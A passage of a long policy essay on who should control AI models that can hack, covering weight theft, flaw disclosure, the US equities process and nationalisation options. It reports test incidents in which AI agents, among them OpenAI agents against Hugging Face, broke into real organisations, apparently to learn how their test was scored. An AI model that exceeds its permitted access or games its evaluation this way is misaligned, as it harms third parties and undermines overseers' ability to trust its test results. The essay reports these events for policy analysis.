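The risk that a company will abuse its own model grows with the number of companies that have one. If each of four companies had an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8 percent. Smith makes the same point when he writes that several companies with superhuman AI would be a set of warlords. Thompson replies in effect that the best defence against AI will be more AI, but rival models help with defence only if someone repairs the flaws they find.

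Competition is better at stopping one company from dominating the others than at preventing abuse. *Reason* notes that politicians in the 2010s expected Facebook's dominance to last unless Washington intervened, and that teenagers then left the site. The lead in hacking models changed hands much faster. But a company that falls behind still has a model that can break into a hospital, and a government can still choose whichever supplier objects least. A law that limits what officials may order a model to do would apply to every supplier. It would also apply to a state-owned laboratory, if someone outside had the clearance to inspect it and the power to stop it.

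## Theft, accidents and repair: the records of companies and states

Whoever holds a hacking model has to guard it, test it without breaking into anyone's systems, and get the flaws it finds repaired. US intelligence agencies have lost material more dangerous than anything publicly known to have been stolen from an AI company. AI companies let models under test attack real organisations in 2026. A company has an advantage in getting flaws repaired because it gains little from keeping them secret, while an intelligence agency can gain a great deal.

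### Guarding the capability

The public first heard of Claude Mythos on 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced it, because the company had left draft blog posts in a database that anyone could open. On announcement day, members of a private group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview without authorisation. They reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models.

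Both failures were embarrassing, but Anthropic could contain them. The drafts only described the model, and Anthropic could cut off the Discord users because they never had its weights. Nobody has shown that anyone has stolen a Mythos model's weights. This is weak reassurance, because a foreign spy service would keep such a theft secret.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file sharing and let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch a month before the release.

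Many owners had not installed the patch by 12 May, when a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British health department put the cost to the health service at £92 million. NotPetya followed on 27 June and cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the total damage above $10 billion, though not all of it was due to EternalBlue, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to move between machines. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. By its account, two hostile states had used an American tool against hospitals and companies in allied countries.

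The CIA had a similar loss. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish Vault 7, documents about how the agency broke into phones, computers and televisions. An internal audit found that the leak had compromised 91 of the more than 500 hacking tools the CIA was using in 2016. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, of leaking the documents. Officials told Reuters that they had known about the breach since late 2016. But the CIA's review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, found that the agency had not noticed the theft until WikiLeaks published the documents, and might never have noticed if the thief had secretly given them to a foreign government.

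Stolen weights could do harm for longer than stolen exploits. EternalBlue became less useful as owners patched their Windows machines, but a thief with a copy of Mythos could keep finding new flaws after maintainers had fixed the old ones.

A state owner could keep the weights in a guarded building, on computers with no outside connection, and give only vetted staff access. These are real protections, but the agencies already had both guarded buildings and vetted staff when they lost their tools, and Schulte had passed the CIA's vetting. A model on an isolated computer also cannot serve the 200 organisations that use Mythos to check their software. The government could require isolation for the copies it uses in secret work and leave the company in private hands.

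The thefts are evidence against assuming that a model would be safe once the state had it. They don't show that companies guard secrets better, because agencies have had to protect hacking tools from the world's best spies for decades, while Anthropic has protected Mythos for less than a year.

### Accidents during tests

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of these agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

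METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported on the incident in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests that its testers had set up wrongly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the public disclosure. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. Models under test at Meta and Google also got into real organisations in 2026. Four companies with different staff and methods had the same kind of accident, which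 suggests that the cause was not one firm's carelessness.

The immediate cause was a failure of the systems built to contain the agents. A state laboratory would have to run the same tests, probably with many of the same engineers, because nobody can find out how well a model hacks without letting it try. Nationalisation might remove the pressure to finish testing before a rival's launch, but a government worried about China would also be in a hurry. It would be more useful to have someone other than the test's designers check, before it starts, that the test network has no route to the outside world. The government could require this check as either owner or regulator.

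Ownership would have more effect on what happens after an accident. Stuxnet, a program that press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and spread far beyond it, reportedly by mistake. A small security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, and by September the American company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Neither government has officially admitted making it.

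OpenAI and Anthropic were slow, but they identified their models and published accounts of what had happened. Hugging Face could also sue OpenAI, whereas the victim of a federal laboratory would first have to overcome the government's immunity from lawsuits it has not agreed to face. A duty to report incidents could cover both companies and federal laboratories, if the law did not exempt secret government work.

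### Repair when a company's model finds the flaw

The best-documented repair of the year involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Calif, a Californian security firm, began checking the language with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July at the request of the PHP Foundation, which maintains it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that a Calif researcher identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's client note *PHP2Shell* (2026) puts the first report to the maintainers on 1 August. The security company Wiz also found the flaw independently in August.

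The foundation had known about the underlying mistake since 2024 but had not worked out how anyone could exploit it or how to fix it. It has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure". The fix required major changes to the core of the language. The maintainers released it on 21 October, 81 days after the earlier of the two reporting dates.

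The secret had leaked by then. On 17 October, one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use the flaws. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* adds that Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them. Three days later, people began posting about the flaws online. One of them, a consultant, later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The security company Chainguard also released repaired software more than six hours early, and the foundation brought its own release forward by a day.

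The NSA told organisations that could not patch at once to take their websites offline, and several European governments did so. Three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. One reason is that Calif and OpenAI found the flaws before most attackers did. Another is that the flaws are hard to exploit on a live server, which was luck. In Hindustan Times' opinion piece *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, a former Pentagon official called this outcome close to the best case and doubted it would happen again once attackers can download a model as good as OpenAI's.

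OpenAI has since proposed a standard procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build and test a repair.
2. Organisations that can protect many others, such as hosting companies, get an early warning.
3. The group informs government. For PHP this included the White House and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
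4. The maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide who is told and when. Each person they tell can help with preparations but may also tell others. The PHP leak came from people who had heard the news but not that it was secret.

Other finders want to shorten the secret period. Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before it published a flaw. On 16 November it cut this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Both argue that once one AI model has found a flaw, another will soon find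 it too, so a long secret period protects attackers more than users.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects the new deadlines to exhaust maintainers until they give up. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken 30 days or less to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31. Her evidence is convincing for ordinary flaws, but PHP would have missed even a 60-day deadline. A finder who held to 30 days would have published the PHP flaws at the end of August, before a repair was available.

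Publishing a flaw also helps attackers who would never have found it themselves. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports, citing Google, that an AI agent found a flaw that one group of attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure. Google saw attacks on only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so a maintainer who cannot fix everything can leave most of them for later, though it is hard to guess which ones attackers will use.

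This kind of deadline starts when the maintainer receives the report, so it does not apply to the thousands of findings that Anthropic has not yet checked or passed on.

### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

When a US agency finds a flaw, it may want to use it rather than report it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the procedure for deciding which to do. "Equities" means the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. They apply to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known.

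1. The agency that has the flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. A secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Those agencies have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object.
4. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to settle the matter.
5. If the experts fail, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. It includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the Pentagon.
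6. If the decision is to disclose, the software's maker should hear within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again a year later.

The agencies are supposed to consider how many people use the software, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, how much damage an attack could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the intelligence they expect to gain and whether they could get it another way. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can limit what the agencies disclose. Such limits could apply if an agency buys flaws, or a model that finds them, under a contract with secrecy terms.

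The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure doesn't show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them. The flaw that EternalBlue exploited would count as disclosed, although Microsoft apparently learned of it only after the agency had used it for more than five years.

The conflict is sharpest inside the NSA, because it both breaks into foreign networks and helps to protect American ones. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows and took public credit. In October it warned the public about PHP, the same year it was reportedly using Mythos to look for ways into Chinese networks. Chinese ministries and American hospitals run many of the same programs, so when the agency keeps a flaw open to break into the ministries, the hospitals remain exposed too.

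Some of the pressure to disclose flaws comes from the government's own hackers. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's White House cybersecurity coordinator, recall that NSA staff considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. Healey and Daniel now argue that AI will find so many flaws that the process needs to change.

Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders would discover about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret flaws within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find a particular flaw within five years would be 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25 percent. If AI models raised the yearly chance to 50 percent, the five-year chance would be 97 percent. The 50 percent figure is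 only an illustration, but Anthropic reports that different finders now discover the same flaws more often, and two teams found the PHP problem within weeks of each other.

Che, in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, describes this as a change from scarcity to abundance, in which flaws that governments used to hoard are becoming available to any educated user of AI. An agency then loses less by disclosing a flaw, because its model can find another. But it might instead keep many flaws for a short time and use each one before somebody else reports it. The yearly review would be far too slow to restrain that.

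The process may also be unable to handle as many flaws as Anthropic finds. According to the first public figures, US agencies disclosed 39 through it in 2023, whereas Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 to maintainers by November 2026. If Anthropic were nationalised, its findings would become government discoveries. Unless the law exempted them, the board would have to consider thousands of flaws a year, or the agencies would have to approve most for disclosure with little review and debate only those they wanted to keep secret.

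The government has a separate channel for defence, called Gold Eagle. Companies can voluntarily send it flaws that AI has found, and it checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to people who can fix them (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises for it overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Treasury and CISA run it with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so a company that reports an unpatched flaw has to trust that it won't be passed to government hackers.

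### One flaw under three kinds of owner

Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in a common operating system on a Monday, and an employee confirms it a week later. The maintainers need two weeks to write a patch, the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws. If the company is private, it follows Anthropic's new 30-day rule. If it is regulated, a hypothetical law requires it to tell the maintainers and a civilian agency as soon as it has confirmed the flaw, and to publish 30 days later. If the state owns it, the state puts the flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose board normally meets once a month.

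| Day | Private company | Regulated company | State owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model flags the flaw | The model flags the flaw | The model flags the flaw |
| 7 | Staff confirm it and tell the maintainers | Staff confirm it and tell the maintainers and the agency | Staff confirm it and submit it to the process |
| 8 | – | – | The NSA tells the other agencies |
| 15 | – | – | The agencies have replied |
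| 21 | The maintainers release a patch | The maintainers release a patch | – |
| 24 | – | – | If the agencies agreed to disclose, the maintainers have heard |
| 37 | The company publishes the details | The company must publish the details | – |
| 38 | – | – | If the agencies agreed, the maintainers release a patch |
| 54 | – | – | If the agencies disagreed, the board has decided |
| 64 | About half of operators have installed the patch | About half of operators have installed the patch | The maintainers hear after the board's decision, or the flaw stays secret |

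The day-64 estimate for the companies uses Verizon's median of 43 days, cited by SecurityWeek, for fixing a flaw that attackers are known to be exploiting. Operators would probably be slower to fix a flaw that nobody had attacked yet. So even with a private company, operators take longer to install the patch than others take to find the flaw, confirm it and write the patch.

The private company's column shows what happens when the company acts promptly. Its staff and any outside firm that checks its findings know about the flaw in the first week, and only the company's own policy requires them to tell anyone. The company could leave the flaw in the queue for months, warn its large customers first, or agree to a quiet request from an intelligence agency to wait. But it has no foreign networks to spy on, and it gets good publicity from each important flaw it helps to fix. ChinaTalk's *Mythos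 and National Power* describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private version of the equities process. Both involve deciding who hears about a flaw first, but Anthropic does not also run a spying operation that would benefit from silence.

Under the imaginary law, the regulated company could not leave a confirmed flaw in the queue. It might still be slow to confirm one, so the law would need a deadline for that too. The new risk is that the agency receiving the report could pass the flaw on for use in attacks. Since 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence is allowed to use them. An American law could forbid the agency from passing on unpatched flaws for use in attacks. But if the law let the agency postpone disclosure on national security grounds, the regulated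 company's timetable could become as slow as the state owner's.

Under the state owner, the people who want to attack hear about the flaw on day 8, while the people who could repair it hear on day 24 at the earliest. Any agency with an interest can object, and a majority of the board can keep the flaw secret. The operating system's maintainers have no vote and do not know that a decision is being made. The delay would sometimes be worth it, for example if the flaw was the only way to see an enemy's preparations for war, but nobody outside the government could check whether a particular delay was justified.

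Private ownership does not stop the government from keeping software flaws secret. If the NSA finds a flaw using its own access to Mythos, the equities process applies and Anthropic may never learn of it. But Anthropic, its partners and other companies are searching the same software with similar models, and any of them may find the flaw and report it. Nationalising one company would bring only that company's searches under the equities process.

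Congress could hold a state-owned laboratory to the same timetable as a regulated company by requiring it to report every confirmed flaw straight to the software's maintainers. An intelligence agency would then lose one of its main reasons for wanting the state to own the laboratory.

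## State ownership: how it would be done and what it would change

A president who wanted the state to own Anthropic or OpenAI would almost certainly need a new law from Congress and enough money to pay close to the market price. Trump told an interviewer on 28 September that he would not nationalise the leading labs, but when asked about taking shares in them, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Most of the proposals that have got any political attention are also about shares, and several would leave the company to decide who can use its hacking models.

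### Why a president probably cannot act alone

On 8 April 1952, with the United States at war in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. The majority held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Courts still use the test Justice Robert Jackson set out in the case, under which a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's permission, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes.

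No current law clearly lets a president seize an AI company. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Ackerman has proposed using emergency economic powers, but these mainly reach property in which foreigners have an interest. The closest fit is a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses to fill certain military orders. Congress had factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether the section covers model weights and data centres. Even if it did, the government could only run the plant to fill the order.

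The steel case also protects an AI company less well than it protected the steelmakers. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order, and the owners got their mills back. A government that held a lab's servers for that long could copy the model weights and keep the copies after returning the servers.

### What Congress could authorise and what it would have to pay

Congress has much more power to take over a company. In 1916 it authorised the president to take over the railways in wartime. Woodrow Wilson did so in December 1917, and the government ran them until March 1920, paying the owners a rent based on past earnings. In July 2008 Congress let a regulator take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac if they got into trouble. A law on AI could transfer to the government all of a company's shares, only some of the voting rights, or only custody of models above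 a certain level of hacking ability.

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally read this as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. They count what the owner loses, so the government would not have to pay extra because a model is especially valuable to its intelligence agencies. It would have to pay for the model's weights as well as the disks that store them, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. In 1949 the Court told the Army to compensate an Omaha laundry for the customers it had lost while the Army was using its plant.

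Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would therefore fail in court unless the judges changed the law. Senator Sanders tries to avoid the problem by calling his 50 percent levy a tax, because taxes do not normally require compensation, but he might lose that argument. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers when it demanded part of their crop, 47 percent in one of the years at issue. The raisin programme was not a tax, so the case does not settle the question, but a judge could well decide that a demand for half of a company's shares also requires compensation.

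### Four forms of state ownership

In a full purchase, the state gets every right over the company at once, along with a consumer chatbot business and debts it may not want.

A controlling stake, meaning more than half of the votes, normally lets the state choose the directors, who can order managers to hold back a model or hand over a copy of the weights. But the other shareholders can sue if the directors sacrifice the business to the government's aims, and a majority of the shares does not always bring control. Before its share offering, Anthropic had given an independent trust the power to elect most of its directors. While such an arrangement lasts, a state that buys 51 percent of the ordinary shares does not control the board.

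A minority stake can give the government almost no control or a great deal, depending on its terms. The US government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel is passive, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*, and comes with no board seat. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share with a veto over releases would give the state more control over a hacking model than 10 percent of the ordinary stock would.

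The state could also build its own laboratory, buy or requisition computing power for it, and hire people away from the companies. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act might get it chips ahead of other buyers. The state would avoid paying for whole companies, but the companies would keep their models. Unless the government also stopped them from training new ones, there would be one more organisation with a state-level hacking capability.

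### The actual proposals

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. A summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a levy on any company that takes at least $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each company would owe half of its shares to a public fund 90 days after the bill became law, or 90 days after passing the threshold if that came later. The shares would have to match the company's existing mix of share classes, so founders whose stock carries extra votes could not hand over only ordinary stock. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. One seat is for an expert in AI safety and another is for a representative of public safety, but none is reserved for computer security or intelligence.

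*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, says the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But if a half stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, they are worth $14 trillion in total, and OpenAI makes up at most a tenth of that. Most of the levy would therefore fall on chipmakers, data-centre owners and other firms without a leading hacking model.

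The payments could also weaken the state's control. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5 percent of its holding every year, and its 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰). The other shareholders could outvote it after the first sale.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect it to drive companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would still tax companies that move if they are managed from the United States or have mostly the same shareholders as before.

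The voluntary stakes under discussion were much smaller. According to Reuters, senior officials held preliminary discussions in early June with AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, about giving shares to the government. The returns would go to public purposes and possibly to households. By July Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give 5 percent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. Daily Maverick reports that some technology investors expect the state to demand 5 to 10 percent as a condition of doing business in America.

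Interviewers have put the Intel deal to Trump as a model, but it is hard to copy. In August 2025 the administration took shares in Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that the company had been promised but had not yet received. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that the chipmaker Nvidia has no equivalent funding to convert. OpenAI and Anthropic have federal contracts, which are payments for work, so the companies would have to donate shares or the government would have to buy them.

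CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump's officials acquired all these stakes without approval from Congress, which did authorise the 2008 bank rescues. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told CBS that the government is supposed to be a referee and now has a stake in some of the teams. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. This incentive is dangerous when the company's model can hack. If blocking an unsafe release cut the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 5 percent, a government with a 10 percent stake would lose $7 billion.

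In an essay on the Schneier on Security blog, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic after they fail in the markets, and splitting each company in two. Public laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run them under strict rules on what they charge. Researchers would get civil-service pay. Investors have so far shown no sign of rejecting Anthropic. If they did, this would be the cheapest kind of full nationalisation, because compensation would be based on a collapsed market price. The government would also have a security reason to step in, because a bankrupt company's creditors will want to sell its model weights.

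Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 became known for the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", quoted in The Cairo Review. Her office's own summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not use the word "nationalization". The phrase had already appeared in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. That bill would make the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for the government in case "artificial superintelligence" seems likely to arise. Nationalisation is one of the options officials would study. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and possibly change itself in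 ways that escape human control. Hacking ability alone would not meet that definition.

Both texts would give the government custody of AI models before any change in ownership. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their model weights on request, and could not release a model if they refused. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a critique of Blackburn's draft, argues that the department would be poor at protecting the weights. Intruders got into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

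| Proposal | What the state would get | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's levy | Half of the shares and votes | Sharing profits, with a public say in decisions |
| Voluntary stakes | About 5 percent, perhaps without votes | Sharing profits and making the industry more popular |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | All of OpenAI and Anthropic, if they fail | AI as a public service |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Blackburn's draft | Testing, access to weights and a study of options | Security |
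| Ackerman | All the leading companies, without payment | Taking a dangerous technology from its owners |

The bills aimed at security transfer no shares, and the share schemes closest to being adopted are mainly about money. Only Ackerman wants full state ownership now on the grounds that the technology is a weapon.

### The price

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, a figure cited by Techdirt. By the end of September the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The table shows what existing shares would cost at each valuation.

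| Share of OpenAI | At $852 billion | At $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $85.2 billion | $140 billion |
| 50% | $426 billion | $700 billion |
| 100% | $852 billion | $1.4 trillion |

A buyer of a whole company often has to offer a premium. At 30 percent above the higher valuation, OpenAI would cost $1.82 trillion. If the government bought newly issued shares instead, a 10 percent stake would cost about $156 billion. That is a ninth of the company's previous value rather than a tenth, because the payment adds to the company's value. The money would go to OpenAI, which could spend it on training bigger models.

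These are very large sums even for the US government. Schneier and Nathan Sanders put federal research and development spending at $200 billion a year, so buying all of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion would cost as much as seven years of it. Reuters cites an estimate by the Cornell professor Nicholas Mulder that governments worldwide have taken more than half a trillion dollars of assets since 2020. Buying OpenAI alone would cost nearly three times that and would leave Anthropic in private hands.

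Shares bought by the state can rise in value. The US government's Intel shares were worth about $50 billion by June 2026, up from less than $10 billion when it acquired them. A government that wants profits could therefore borrow to buy AI shares and come out ahead, though it could also lose heavily if the market fell. Buying is a worse deal for a government that wants security, because OpenAI's price reflects the profits investors expect from selling AI to as many people as possible. If the government planned to restrict the best models, it would be paying for profits it meant to give up.

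### Whether the state could act in time

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took ten weeks to pass a law making the federal government responsible for screening airline passengers, and the new agency took another year to staff the checkpoints. If Congress had started on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and moved at the same pace, it would have passed a law in mid-June 2026 and the state would have completed the takeover in June 2027. Anthropic had lost its lead by 1 September 2026 at the latest, at least nine months before the takeover would have been complete.

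The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is a more favourable comparison. Their regulator took control about five weeks after the 2008 law, partly because it already supervised the companies and left most of their staff in place. If passing a law had taken ten weeks and the handover five, the state would have taken charge of Anthropic in late July, with five or six weeks of the lead left by the most generous measure. A dispute over the price need not delay the takeover, because Congress can let the government take possession first and settle the payment in court later, as it does with land.

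A minority stake is the only form of state ownership that can be arranged quickly. Trump announced the government's stake in Intel within days of calling for the company's chief executive to resign. But a passive stake does the least for security, because it gives the state no say over which models the company releases or who can use them. A government that took over every leading lab would not have to worry about which was ahead, but it would need several times as much money as taking over one, and it would have to run them all.

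### Would the staff stay?

The people who build the models could leave after a nationalisation. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. They were defending their chief executive and the value of their shares, and a nationalisation could threaten both. Federal employees on the general pay scale earn at most a little under $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers. If the government bought the company at the market price, many employees would also become rich on the day of the takeover and have one less reason to stay.

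Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that people who dislike civil-service pay will go elsewhere. They assume that by the time the state takes over, private labs may no longer be able to pay much more, which is plausible after a crash but not while investors are bidding for AI companies. If the state bought only Anthropic, OpenAI could hire Anthropic's engineers the same week. If it bought every American lab, engineers would have fewer places to go, though some could work abroad. The government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, which would be a problem for foreign staff.

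The state could keep more people by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory at commercial salaries. Some researchers might prefer a public laboratory, and both companies' founders said they wanted to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Many people would therefore probably leave after a hostile takeover of one company, and fewer after an agreed one. Those who leave take their knowledge of how to train such a model with them, and the state cannot recover it by paying compensation.

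### Faster, slower or no longer racing

Procurement rules and lost staff would probably slow a state laboratory at first, but a single owner could put the computing power of several companies into one training run. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would end rival training runs to save money and energy, while a government worried about China might use the freed computing power to build a larger model.

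The owner's goals matter at least as much as its efficiency. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei backed proposals to develop frontier models at a deliberate pace so that safety work could keep up. CoinGape reports that Trump rejected this, citing competition with China. If his administration had owned the labs then, they would probably have been under more pressure to move fast. A later president might want to slow development, and the government could then slow every lab it owned without needing rivals to trust each other.

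Public ownership would end racing between American companies only if it covered all of the leading ones. Passive stakes of 5 percent in each would change little, because the managers would still gain by beating their rivals. Sanders's commission could do more with half of the votes in every company. But the bill requires the commissioners to promote fair competition as well as public safety, and an order to stop competing would be hard to reconcile with the duty to promote competition.

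### China and the allies

State ownership could also turn a race between companies into a race between governments. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, and its engineers' work at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often describe China's labs as nationalised in all but name. Each side reads the other's limited measures as preparation for war. If Washington bought Anthropic, officials in Beijing who want tighter control of Chinese labs would have a much stronger case.

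Allies might react badly too. After a takeover, a German power company that let Anthropic check its code would be showing it to a foreign government. Reuters expects governments outside America to panic and invest in their own AI industries if Washington starts taking stakes in AI companies. Some have already begun investing. India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support, and the Gulf states are building AI with sovereign wealth, according to Tech Policy Press.

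State ownership could help some allies. Britain or Australia, which now depend on a company's choice of partners, might get a treaty that guarantees access to the best defensive models. The countries most likely to get such treaties already share intelligence with the United States, so the treaties would do little for a bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya.

### Why China steers its companies without owning them

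China's government could take over an AI company far more easily than the American government. It has mostly not done so, because it can already steer such companies by other means. The Cairo Review lists model registration, data rules, control over computing power, security reviews and government purchasing. State-owned enterprises also build large computing centres and form partnerships with private labs, which gives officials influence over what the labs work on.

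A state may need very few shares to get a say in how a company is run. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The US government holds about 10 percent of Intel but has no board seat.

Beijing also has a reason not to nationalise its AI labs. The best ones depend on young engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to try new designs. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. Official Chinese plans emphasise attracting talent and supporting private firms, which suggests that the government shares this worry. The Cairo Review sees China's main danger as the state gradually steering labs too much, and the American danger as a rushed takeover in a crisis.

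Beijing might still nationalise a lab that had become indispensable and was resisting the state, or do so in a war over Taiwan. It would probably try tighter licensing, direct instructions and compulsory government access first.

China shows that a state can control an AI company without buying it, but much of its method would not work in America. A Chinese company has little hope of defeating an unwelcome government instruction in court, whereas Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Pentagon. An American official who wants lasting control over how a company releases its models therefore needs a law specifying what the company must do.

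## Binding regulation: what the rules would require

In early December 2026, no US federal law required a company to let outsiders test a hacking model before using or selling it. California makes large developers publish safety plans, and the European Union can order a model off its market. The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises and, in June, on an export law that Congress wrote for other goods. Several bills would replace these measures with permanent rules. The bills differ most in who could stop a model, how quickly, and whether that power would cover a model that only the company's own staff use.

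### The working parts

A strong law on this capability would let shareholders keep the company but give a public agency some control over the capability's custody, its release and who can use it. The law would need seven parts.

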